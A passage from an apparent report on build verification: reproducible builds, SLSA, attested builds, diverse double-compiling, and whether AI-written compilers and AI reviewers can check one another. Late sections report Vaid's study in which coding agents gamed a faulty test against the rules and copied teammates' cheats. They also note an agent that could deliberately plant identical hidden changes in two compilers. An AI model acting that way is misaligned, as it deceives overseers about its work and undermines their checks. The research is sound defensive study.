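| A harmful instruction in release.yml | No |
| A tampered tool that every rebuilder installs | No |

The last two rows matter most when an agent maintains the build. If the agent's release.yml downloads a tampered compiler, the rebuilders will download the same one, and all their digests will match.

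Rebuilders can't avoid this by using a different compiler. Two compilers usually translate the same C code into different machine instructions, so the files would differ even without tampering.

Building more of the tools from source can expose some faults. After the late-2025 NixOS release, Engelen reproduced the smallest installer, as described in *Reproducing the NixOS Minimal ISO* (2025). The build started from a 2020 copy of the system and used almost no ready-made NixOS packages, so it would expose tampering with the packages that NixOS normally downloads. But NixOS's build instructions specify the seed, so a tampered program in the seed would still have entered Engelen's build. A few tools, such as the one for the Go language, also came from their makers as finished binaries.

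Muto and Suzaki propose recording which files a build opens, so that others can check that it used the intended tools and inputs. Such records would help trace a bad copy of strip, but only after someone had identified it as bad.

### Should SLSA require rebuilds?

David A. Wheeler, a software security researcher, wanted SLSA to include verified reproducible builds. SLSA instead relies on hardened platforms and treats independent rebuilding as one optional way to meet its requirements.

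There is a good argument for Wheeler's position. Hardening gives Tomas indirect evidence, such as an auditor's report that the platform isolates builds and protects its keys. A rebuild tests the file he is about to install, and it can expose a dishonest administrator, a threat that Build Level 3 explicitly does not cover. Bastin and Galowicz make a similar case from their own project, DevGuard, which builds its container images on GitHub and again on a German GitLab service, then compares the digests. They consider this a stronger guarantee against tampering during the build than provenance alone.

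SLSA objects that rebuilds don't address threats to the source, the dependencies or the distribution of a package. The objection is right about the source but seems too broad about distribution. A tool like repro-threshold checks the file a user is about to install, so it would also detect if somebody had replaced that file during distribution.

SLSA also warns that rebuilders must be truly independent, because a flaw in software they all use could let an attacker compromise them all. This is a fair concern, since most rebuilders run rebuilderd. But it is hardly an argument for relying on a single platform, where one successful attack is enough anyway.

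The practical objections are stronger. Some builds are hard to make reproducible, and closed-source companies have few acceptable ways to involve outsiders. Fewer than a fifth of popular Python releases match when rebuilt, so a strict requirement would exclude most of PyPI. Debian's results show that match rates can improve, but they took more than a decade of work and thousands of repairs.

SLSA was therefore probably right not to require rebuilds at its existing levels, but it could have added a higher level to show which packages had been reproduced. A package that five organisations have reproduced can have the same Build Level as one that nobody has checked, so Tomas can't tell them apart by level. SLSA leaves open the possibility of build levels above 3.

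### Evidence from the processor

Some builds are too secret, too variable or too expensive to repeat. Reproducing a large AI model's weights, for example, would require repeating its training. A hardware-attested build offers another kind of evidence. It runs in a trusted execution environment, which the processor isolates from the rest of the computer, and the processor signs a statement about what happened there.

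Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe a system of this kind from their company, Confidential.ai. For logtrim it would work as follows:

1. The processor starts an isolated virtual machine and computes a digest of the software loaded into it, known as the measurement.
2. Kettle, running inside, records the digests of the source, dependencies and tools.
3. It builds logtrim and writes a SLSA provenance record that includes the binary's digest.
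4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the SHA-256 digest of that record.
5. Tomas's program checks the signature against the chip maker's public key. It then compares the measurement with the expected value, the record with the report, and the binary with the record.

If a cloud company's administrator changed Kettle before it started, the measurement wouldn't match. Changing the record or the binary afterwards would make one of the other comparisons fail. Tomas doesn't have to repeat the build, and the build doesn't have to be reproducible.

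The build may run untrusted code. As Arko and Asad explain, *Attestable Builds* (2025), by Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, runs the build in a further sandbox to deal with this. A small program outside that sandbox records the source's digest before the build starts and the artifact's digest when it ends. Kettle's makers plan to add an inner sandbox but haven't yet. Until they do, a malicious step in release.yml may have a better chance of interfering with the program that writes the record.

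Tomas also needs to know the right measurement, and for that he again depends on reproducible builds. Kettle publishes the source and build instructions for its virtual machine, so anyone can rebuild it and compute the expected measurement. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which applies the idea to private software, likewise requires the builder to be open source and reproducible, or at least to have public binaries. Reproducing one builder is much easier than reproducing every package it builds, but whoever reproduces the builder still has to trust their own tools.

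That design can keep both the source and the artifact secret. Let *S* be the source, *C* the build configuration and *B* the artifact. The processor signs a digest of three values:

```
H(S), H(C), measurement(B)
```

An outsider learns that source code matching the first digest, built with a configuration matching the second, produced an artifact with the given measurement. The configuration could still contain a dangerous setting, which somebody with access to the files would have to check for separately.

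With attestation, Tomas must also trust the chip maker, its signing keys and the firmware that controls the isolation, but he no longer has to trust the cloud company's software or the administrators who can change it. Arko and Asad go further in their summary, claiming that a verifier doesn't have to trust the operators. But their threat model excludes invasive physical attacks, and the operator has the best access to the machine.

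An attacker with the right equipment might intercept the traffic between processor and memory, disturb the chip while it runs, or open it up. Attackers could also exploit any flaws in the firmware until the maker fixes them. Anyone who extracted a signing key from a processor could presumably sign false reports that pass every check. Platforms at different companies may share the same weakness, because Kettle supports only AMD and Intel chips.

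In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), Ron and Monperrus avoid the need for special hardware by running the compiler in a virtual machine that also produces a mathematical proof of the computation. Tomas could check the proof without repeating the build or trusting the computer that ran it. The proof shows that the claimed compiler turned the claimed source into this binary. If someone has tampered with that compiler, the proof will still be valid. An attestation from Kettle will be valid too, because it would correctly list the tampered compiler's digest.

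## How does diverse double-compiling test a compiler?

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) checks a compiler using a different one, even though the two normally produce different binaries. The tester uses an unrelated compiler to build a copy of the suspect compiler from source, then uses that copy to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final result should match it bit for bit.

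The programmer Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a few sentences in 1998. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), a reposted conference paper from 2005, named the idea and worked it out for compilers that compile themselves. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), extends the method to compilers built with a different compiler and adds a formal proof and harder tests.

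### The procedure

Suppose Mara's build platform compiles logtrim with a compiler called minic. Jonas has downloaded the binary of minic 5 and wants to know whether it matches its published source. Minic's developers say they built the binary with minic 4, which makes minic 4 its parent. Jonas also needs a second compiler unrelated to minic, which we'll call oakcc. Both compilers are invented for this example.

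| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| `cA` | The compiler binary under test | minic 5, as downloaded |
| `sA` | The source of that compiler | The source of minic 5 |
| `sP` | The source of its parent | The source of minic 4 |
| `cT` | The second compiler | oakcc |

Jonas should start with a regeneration check, which repeats the official build. He has the minic 4 binary compile the minic 5 source and checks that the result matches the file he downloaded. Wheeler compares this to the control in an experiment. If the check fails, Jonas probably lacks some setting or input from the original build, and DDC would fail for the same reason.

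The check can also expose careless tampering. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* recounts that Thompson's tampered compiler had a bug that made it one byte longer every time somebody recompiled it. But a tampered compiler without such a bug reproduces itself perfectly, so passing the check doesn't show that minic is free of tampering.

DDC itself then takes three steps:

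1. In stage 1, oakcc compiles the source of minic 4.
2. In stage 2, the result of stage 1 compiles the source of minic 5.
3. Jonas compares the result of stage 2 with the binary he downloaded.

In symbols:

```
stage1 = compile(sP, cT)
stage2 = compile(sA, stage1)
test:    is stage2 identical to cA?
```

The developers of many compilers compile the source once, then use the result to compile the same source again, so that the released compiler benefits from its own latest optimisations. The parent's source `sP` and the compiler's source `sA` are then the same, and Jonas uses that one source for both stages.

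### An honest minic and a tampered one

The table shows two runs with invented digests. In the right-hand column, an attacker put a self-copying change into the binary of minic 4, and the developers unknowingly used that binary to build minic 5. The published source is clean in both columns.

| File or step | Honest minic | Tampered minic |
|---|---|---|
| Binary of minic 4 | 52c8... | b60d... |
| Binary of minic 5, as downloaded | 7d20... | e4f9... |
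| Regeneration check: the minic 4 binary compiles the source of minic 5 | 7d20... (passes) | e4f9... (passes) |
| Stage 1: oakcc compiles the source of minic 4 | 31ab... | 31ab... |
| Stage 2: the stage 1 result compiles the source of minic 5 | 7d20... | 7d20... |
| Does stage 2 match the download? | Yes | No |

Both stages give the same results in both columns because they use only oakcc and the clean source. The tampered binaries never run during DDC, so they cannot copy the change into the result.

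### Why only stage 2 has to match

In the honest column, the stage 1 file has the digest 31ab..., which matches neither minic 4 nor minic 5. This is normal, because DDC does not assume that different compilers produce the same binary. Wheeler complains that people keep thinking it does. A typo in the 2005 paper may have added to the confusion, since one sentence seems to require the stage 1 result to match too. He has corrected it on his page.

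If oakcc and minic both compile a C program that prints the result of 2+2, they will almost certainly produce different files, but both files will print 4 when run. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another program. Stage 1 and the honest minic 4 are two translations of the same source, so they contain different instructions but do the same job. When they compile the source of minic 5, they should therefore output the same file.

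Stage 1 can run on a different type of processor. Suppose oakcc only makes programs for an old workstation, while minic's source describes a compiler that makes programs for PCs. The stage 1 result would run on the workstation and output a PC version of minic 5, which Jonas could compare with his download.

This works only if the parent's source describes a deterministic compiler and doesn't depend on anything that the C language leaves open. Wheeler gives the example of a program that reads a whole number and adds one. If the input is 5, the program will print 6 whichever correct C compiler built it. If the input is 2,147,483,648, the result may differ between compilers, because the C standard guarantees only a much smaller range for that type. A compiler's source may contain many such weak spots, but they matter only if the compiler reaches them while compiling the source of the compiler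 under test, which is the only input DDC gives it.

### What the proof establishes

Wheeler's main theorem is that if stage 2 and the binary under test are identical, the binary corresponds exactly to its source. This means that it does what the source specifies, with nothing added or left out. For minic the argument goes as follows:

1. Oakcc translates the source of minic 4 correctly, so the stage 1 result behaves as that source specifies.
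2. The source of minic 4 describes a compiler that correctly translates the source of minic 5. The stage 2 result therefore corresponds to the source of minic 5.
3. The download is identical to the stage 2 result, so it corresponds to the source too.

Jonas has to justify the assumptions behind the first two steps, but those steps don't involve the downloaded binary, so nothing hidden in it can affect them. The argument also doesn't require minic to be deterministic. If it weren't, Jonas would probably not get a match, but a match would still mean the same thing.

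Determinism matters for another theorem, which shows when DDC won't raise a false alarm. If the developers built minic 5 as they described, with an honest parent, and a few technical conditions hold, then stage 2 must match. This theorem needs nine assumptions, while the main one needs five. A third theorem shows that the parent's binary is honest if an earlier compiler translated the parent's source correctly.

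If there is a mismatch, Jonas therefore knows that at least one of the nine assumptions is false, but not which one. Somebody may have tampered with minic, oakcc may have a bug, or Jonas may have used the wrong settings. Even a harmless binary can fail the test. If someone had added a few unused bytes to the end of minic 5, it would still behave correctly but would no longer match.

A computer program found all three proofs, and a separate program checked every step. Wheeler also used a third program to show that the assumptions don't contradict each other. These checks make the logic very secure, but they can't show that the assumptions are true of a real compiler on a real machine. Jonas will usually have good reasons to think that oakcc doesn't tamper with minic, but no proof. Wheeler therefore describes a successful test as closer to a legal proof than a mathematical one.

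### How good the second compiler has to be

The second compiler, which Wheeler calls "trusted", only has to translate the parent's source correctly, including any non-standard language features that source uses. It may be slow and full of bugs, and may even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test.

A hidden change in a compiler has a trigger, which is the condition that sets it off, and a payload, which is what it then does. DDC gives a false assurance mainly when the second compiler has a trigger and payload with exactly the same effect as the ones in the compiler under test:

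| Second compiler | Result if minic is honest | Result if minic is tampered |
|---|---|---|
| Translates the parent's source correctly, whatever its other faults | Match | Mismatch |
| Makes an accidental error in the parent's source | Mismatch, if the error affects the output | Almost certainly a mismatch |
| Has a different hidden change that affects minic | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Has the same hidden change as the tampered minic | Mismatch | Match |

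As the defender, Jonas has an unusual advantage because he can choose the second compiler after the attack and repeat the test with several others. To be sure of avoiding detection, an attacker has to tamper with every compiler Jonas might choose and make all the changes produce identical results.

Wheeler suggests several ways to make such an overlap less likely. Jonas could use a compiler from another organisation that shares no code with minic, or one that is much older than minic. An old compiler is convincing only if Jonas can prove the age of his copy, ideally with the original disks. He could also write a simple compiler and keep it private, or rename things in the parent's source so that a trigger no longer matches it. An earlier version of minic would be a weak choice, since the attacker may have tampered with a common ancestor.

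John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a well-known reason to doubt this kind of independence. They found in an experiment that programs written independently by different people tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that DDC looks for a deliberate, self-copying change rather than shared bugs, and that the developers of two compilers are extremely unlikely to write such a change by accident. Mature compilers have also usually compiled themselves many times, so shared errors in that task are probably rare. Wheeler's reply is good as long as no malicious person or AI agent has worked on both compilers.

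Even if Jonas trusts oakcc, Mara may have good reasons not to compile logtrim with it. Oakcc may be too slow or lack features that logtrim needs. More importantly, Mara would then depend on oakcc alone. As long as she uses minic and Jonas checks it with oakcc, an attacker has to compromise both compilers.

### The source still needs a reader

A match means Jonas can learn what minic does by reading its source, but the source may still be harmful. In 2016, people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-tracking calls to the programs it compiled. Wheeler notes that DDC would not typically detect such additions.

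Jonas also has to read the parent's source. An attacker could put a self-copying change into the source of minic 4 and remove it before minic 5. Stage 1 would correctly translate the malicious source, and the resulting compiler would add the change to stage 2. The download contains the same change, so it would match stage 2. This doesn't contradict the main theorem, which assumes that the source of minic 4 describes a compiler that translates minic 5 correctly.

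Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack. He recommends running DDC on every release before anyone compiles with it, and warns that comparing only the oldest and newest source would miss the change. Reading every version is a lot of work if an agent rewrites large parts of the compiler each month. It is less work when the compiler is its own parent, because each test then requires reading only one source.

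### Tests on tcc, Lisp and GCC

Wheeler first tested DDC on the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), using GCC, the standard C compiler on most Linux systems, as the second compiler. The files did not match at first, for two reasons unrelated to tampering.

One was a bug in how tcc converted certain numbers. It made tcc use longer instructions than necessary in a few places when compiled by itself, but not when compiled by GCC. The bug was on tcc's own to-do list, but Wheeler learned this only after laboriously tracking it down. The other was a 12-byte constant in which tcc filled only 10 bytes, leaving old data in the other two. After small changes to tcc's source, the files matched exactly.

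This test showed that the procedure works, but it is weak evidence about tcc itself. GCC had also built the first tcc in the series, so a hidden change in GCC could have affected both sides of the comparison.

The Lisp test used a corrupt compiler. Goerigk had written two small compilers for a version of Lisp, one correct and one that altered a login program and preserved this behaviour when it compiled itself. Both translated an ordinary program identically, and both passed the regeneration check. Wheeler then ran DDC with an unrelated Lisp system as the second compiler. The result matched the correct binary but not the corrupt one, and the differences included code that checked specifically for the login program. The cause was easy to find because the correct compiler's source fits on about a page. The same search could take a long time in a large compiler.

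Wheeler tested GCC, using Intel's icc as the second compiler, to find out whether DDC works on a compiler of industrial size. At the time, icc was proprietary, and GCC's licence did not allow its code to be included in proprietary products, so the two compilers probably shared very little code.

Most of the difficulty came before the comparison:

- Wheeler had hoped to test the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but Fedora had not recorded enough information to recreate it. He had to build his own binary to test.
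- Icc could not easily compile several newer versions of GCC, so he settled on the old version 3.0.4.
- The build stored the full name of its working folder in the finished compiler, so both sides had to use the same folder name.
- One build step used an outdated form of a standard command, which current systems no longer accepted by default.
- GCC's documentation described a build in which each new compiler recompiles everything. In fact the build copied one library from the previous stage, so the finished compiler was a mixture of two compilers' work.

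The copied library caused a mismatch that Wheeler found extremely time-consuming to explain. After he corrected the build, all seven files of the finished compiler matched bit for bit, including a main program of about 6.2 million bytes. The test covered only GCC's C compiler, not its compilers for other languages.

Some of these obstacles would be smaller today. Debian now records its build environments and blocks many packages that don't rebuild identically, and diffoscope makes it easier to find the cause of a mismatch. Wheeler says he wishes he'd had diffoscope at the time. A suitable second compiler may still be hard to find, especially for a language with only one compiler.

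### Later uses

The best-known later use of DDC is on GNU Mes, a small C compiler and interpreter that its developers intend as a starting point for building whole systems. Developers compiled it on three Linux distributions (Guix, Nix and Debian) with three major versions of GCC, and got identical Mes compilers. They later got the same result with tcc. Wheeler believes this was the first publicly acknowledged use of DDC on a binary apart from his own. He thinks it raises confidence only somewhat, because the three distributions share many components and all used GCC.

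Other examples are smaller. In his 2023 master's thesis in Stockholm, which Wheeler lists as follow-on work, Niklas Rosencrantz carries out a trusting-trust attack on cryptocurrency software, with a hypothetical theft, and uses DDC as the defence. Malka and colleagues mention Camlboot, which builds the tools for the OCaml language from source and checks the result by diverse compilation.

If no suitable second compiler exists, people can make one. mjg59 (2022), in *Compiling Rust with GCC*, a comment on the news site LWN, proposes writing a tiny assembler directly in machine code, then using it to build a better assembler, followed by a simple C compiler, an old version of GCC and finally a modern one. Another commenter objected that this is just Thompson's old advice to build your own tools, not DDC. That is fair for building the compiler, but if Jonas then uses his homemade compiler to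 test minic and gets a match, everyone with the same copy of minic can benefit, even if they would never use his compiler.

Few people will want to run DDC themselves. Wheeler suggests that government agencies or other widely trusted organisations could test important compilers and publish digests of the matching binaries and source. To use such a list, Tomas would need to know which compiler built logtrim, and logtrim's provenance record may not include that.

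### Does the method cover strip?

In the NixOS experiment, the tampered tool was strip, which processes programs after the compiler has finished. Malka and colleagues argue that DDC would miss it because DDC varies the compiler but not a tool like strip, so the same tampered copy would be used on both sides of the comparison and cause no difference between them. Critics of the paper answer that DDC can also vary the environment, meaning the operating system and the other tools, including strip.

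The dissertation supports the critics' account of what the method can do. Wheeler says testers can cover tools such as assemblers and loaders by redefining "compiler" to include everything they want to check, up to all the software on a machine, and running DDC in a different environment that they trust. The 2005 paper gives the same advice.

The proof also assumes that nothing in the environment interferes with the result. If Jonas ran both stages with the tampered strip, he would break this assumption, so the false match wouldn't be a counterexample to the theorem. But he might not know he had broken it.

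But Wheeler writes that the stages "could be performed on the same or on different environments". In his GCC test, he treated the assembler, linker and archiver as external tools and ran every compilation on the same type of Fedora system. A tampered assembler on that system could have affected both sides of the comparison in the way Malka and colleagues describe.

Suppose the attacker has tampered with strip but not with minic's compiler code, and the developers ran strip on the finished minic 5. Whether Jonas notices depends on which copy of strip he uses:

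| strip in stage 1 | strip in stage 2 | Does DDC expose the change? |
|---|---|---|
| The tampered copy | The tampered copy | No |
| An unrelated program that does the same job | The tampered copy | No |
| An unrelated program that does the same job | A new copy that Jonas built from source in stage 1 | Yes |

The last row follows Wheeler's advice to count such tools as part of the compiler. This works because the tampered copy never runs during the test. The middle row shows that using a different strip program once is not enough if the old one processes the final file.

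Malka and colleagues are therefore right about DDC as people usually describe it, with only a second compiler, but wrong if they mean that the method can't be extended to `strip`. But nobody appears to have published such an extended test for a whole Linux distribution. Wheeler left recompiling an entire operating system for future work, along with a test using a much older system on a different processor. Either would require the source code of every tool involved and an independent replacement for each tool that could change the finished files.

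## Can AI-written tools check one another?

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) needs a second compiler, and a suitable one can be hard to find. AI agents can now write one from scratch. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build version 6.9 of Linux for three types of processor.

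*I wrote a full optimizing compiler in a week with AI* describes another example, a compiler for the language Darklang. The coding agent Claude Code wrote every line of it over two weeks. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) reports on Axon, which a coding agent wrote under a developer's supervision, along with machine-checked proofs about its central parts.

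Jonas could therefore use an AI-written compiler instead of oakcc when he tests minic. He would need to know whether the new compiler works correctly and whether it could contain the same hidden change as minic.

### How much Claude's compiler owes to GCC

The agents had no internet access, but Carlini let them use GCC as a reference. When they first tried to compile Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler compile the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault involved at least one of the files Claude's compiler had compiled, and an agent could narrow it down by having GCC compile some of those files instead.

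The finished compiler still needed GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs. Linux limits this code to 32 kilobytes, and Claude's compiler produced more than 60. The compiler's assembler and linker were also still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. If Jonas wanted to check GCC, he would have to do without these GCC tools, because a tampered one could affect both sides of the comparison.

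Claude's training is a less direct link. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) finds that the compiler's design is much like that of LLVM, the compiler system he created. He concludes that the code of LLVM and GCC was in the training data, and that Claude effectively translated large parts of it into Rust. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* reports that searches for some of the new compiler's comments found no matches elsewhere. Both accounts may be right, since a translation doesn't have to keep the comments.

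This shared ancestry probably does little harm to DDC. A trusting-trust change in GCC would exist only in its binary, so a model couldn't learn it from GCC's published source, though it could pick up ordinary mistakes there.

### What random testing found

Carlini reports that the compiler passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The agents had worked for two weeks to pass such tests, so programs they had never seen are a better check. Regehr's research group made two generators of random C programs, Csmith and YARPGen, each of which has found hundreds of compiler defects (Regehr, 2026). YARPGen can predict what its programs should print. Testers compile each Csmith program with two compilers and compare how the results behave, because Csmith can't predict the correct output.

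Early results in a GitHub issue showed that Claude's compiler had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, silently producing programs that did the wrong thing. Regehr then ran YARPGen himself. Each time he found a miscompiled program, he used a tool to shrink it to a few lines and asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen tests run overnight and about 200,000 Csmith tests found no more errors.

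Most of the bugs were basic. In one, the compiler assumed that converting a number to a smaller type never changes it. If a program stores 300 in an 8-bit number, the value becomes 44, but the compiler might still use 300 to decide which part of the program to run. Regehr says people make such mistakes when they write a C compiler without reading the language standard carefully.

Regehr found that 11 small repairs were enough for Claude's compiler to handle hundreds of thousands of new programs from his generators. This counts against Lattner's prediction, made two weeks earlier, that the compiler wouldn't generalise well beyond its test suite. But the generators use only part of the C language and don't test whether a compiler rejects invalid programs. Shape of Code found that Claude's compiler accepts many invalid programs.

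Rinard's tests of the Axon compiler had a similar outcome. At first, most random inputs exposed a defect or made Axon discard one of its own optimisations. After a few repairs, new random inputs exposed no more problems. Coding agents wrote the compiler, the tests and the repairs. Rinard examined each repair for signs that the agent had merely satisfied the tests, and found none.

### What random testing would miss

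Regehr can be fairly confident that Claude's compiler still miscompiles fewer than 1 in 67,000 programs, at least of the kind that YARPGen generates. If the rate were 1 in 67,000, the chance of 200,000 clean tests in a row would be about 5%.

This is good evidence about accidental mistakes, which tend to affect many different programs. An attacker, however, can choose a trigger that random programs almost never set off, such as Thompson's two, the login program and the compiler itself. If a trigger responded to one random program in a billion, 200,000 tests would have about a 0.02% chance of finding it.

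Reading the source could reveal a trigger there, but few people will want to read 100,000 lines that nobody wrote by hand. Regehr says that Codex's fixes seem to work, but that he doesn't know whether they are otherwise good and doesn't want to understand the code. DDC wouldn't reveal such a trigger, since it shows only that a binary matches its source.

### A second compiler for $20,000

Even so, cheap compilers remove an obstacle to DDC, the shortage of suitable second compilers. Claude's compiler could be good enough despite its faults, because the second compiler only has to translate the source of minic 4 correctly. The programs it produces are slower than GCC's with all optimisations switched off, but that hardly matters if Jonas runs the result once. It also accepts invalid programs, which doesn't matter here.

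Agents might also write replacements for other tools. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presents a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which AI models reimplement entire programs without access to the original source code. A replacement for `strip` would help anyone who wanted to extend DDC beyond the compiler.

Nobody appears to have published a DDC run with an AI-written compiler. GCC would be an obvious target, but its recent versions are written in C++, which a C compiler can't compile. Carlini's list of programs that Claude's compiler can build doesn't include another C compiler. Jonas would also need a Rust compiler to build Claude's compiler, which is written in Rust, and any tampering in the Rust compiler's binary could spread to the binary of Claude's compiler.

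A more serious problem arises if the same AI model maintains minic and writes the compiler that checks it. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had a coding agent write a second agent from a 926-word specification, then had the second agent write a third from the same specification. He warns that compromised model weights could silently affect every program generated this way, and compares them to Thompson's compiler. Two sessions of one model are still unlikely to put the same hidden change into both compilers by chance, but an agent that can see both projects could more plausibly do so deliberately.

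### Three checks and one shared fault

Mara may also want AI tools to review changes to minic's source. Here, ordinary shared mistakes matter much more than they do in DDC. Suppose she uses three AI reviewers, and each misses 5% of harmful changes. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same harmful change is:

```
0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 = 0.0125%
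```

That is 1 in 8,000. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that a harmful change falls into a blind spot that all three reviewers share. The chance that all three miss it becomes:

```
0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 = 0.0101 = about 1%
```

This is about 80 times as high. The shared blind spot is a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several supposedly independent checks at once. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would leave the miss rate at about 1%. If Mara could reduce the chance of a shared blind spot to 0.1%, the three reviewers would together miss about 0.11% of harmful changes.

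Mara can measure each reviewer's 5% with a few hundred planted faults, but measuring the shared 1% takes many more. As shared faults get rarer, measuring them soon becomes impossible. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates life-critical software requires, and that the other arguments for independence aren't strong enough to justify assuming it.

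### Separately written programs, 1986 and 2026

Engineers faced this problem long before AI. In multi-version (or N-version) programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority result. This greatly improves reliability if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

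Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed.

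The two universities used different compilers, operating systems and computers, yet all the common faults in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both. They were mostly subtle errors of reasoning, which changing the computer doesn't correct. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these cases.

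In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used the original specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million more. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would be expected to fail together on about 115 tests, but the researchers observed 429. The difference was much larger within a single language. At least two of the 13 Pascal programs would be expected to fail together on about 3 tests, but they did so on 419.

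One geometry mistake caused many of the shared failures. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 covers them. If the given radius was 6, these programs would have wrongly reported that the points didn't fit.

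Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Voting can outweigh one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, close to the 419 tests on which programs in every language failed together.

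The problem is small and precisely specified, and the researchers generated only one program for each combination of agent system, model and language. Still, the pattern is close to the one from 1986. Many AI-written versions are better than one, but Mara shouldn't multiply their failure rates together.

### The same wrong answer from different models

Larger studies of language models, using multiple-choice questions, also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a separate set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

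The random baseline makes the models look somewhat more alike than they are. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so unrelated people would also pick the same ones more often than chance. But this doesn't help Mara, who needs reviewers that make different mistakes.

After controlling for the other factors the researchers measured, models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger one. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern holds for code review, replacing mediocre reviewers with excellent ones would reduce the number of mistakes, but the reviewers would be more likely to share those that remained.

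Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade the others. The graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. An AI reviewer could likewise approve a faulty change because it would have made the same mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often selected a wrong answer instead.

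None of these studies tested whether models overlook the same malicious changes in a compiler or a release file. Their results make it unsafe to assume that Mara's reviewers err independently, but she can't use those results to justify the shared 1% or any other figure.

### When agents see each other's work

Agents can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so any correct program would fail it. The rules forbade code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

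When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents could still see the code, almost always labelled "rejected", and 59 of 172 cheated. In another, Vaid placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

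Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and 14 of the 17 experiments used only one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in its tests and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so these results don't establish which company's models are safer. The agents were also trying to pass a test, which is very different from sabotaging a compiler.

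The study does show that agents working in one repository may not provide independent opinions. In Carlini's project, 16 agents shared their code and left each other notes. If one had found a way to pass a test without fixing the bug, the others could have read it. Shape of Code found that one part of the project's compiler, meant to remove repeated calculations, has no effect, although nothing indicates that an agent did this to cheat.

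Separating the agents seems to help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. Honest warnings also helped, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

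### Which differences are worth having

People who want independent checks can vary who writes the tools, what they use to write them and where they run them. The published evidence is uneven:

| What differs | Evidence | What the checks may still share |
|---|---|---|
| The developers | Knight and Leveson found common faults across two universities | The specification and its difficult parts |
| The AI agent | In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents failed on exactly the same tests | Training data, or even the same company's models |
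| The programming language | The same was true of 81 of 146 pairs in different languages | The reasoning behind the code |
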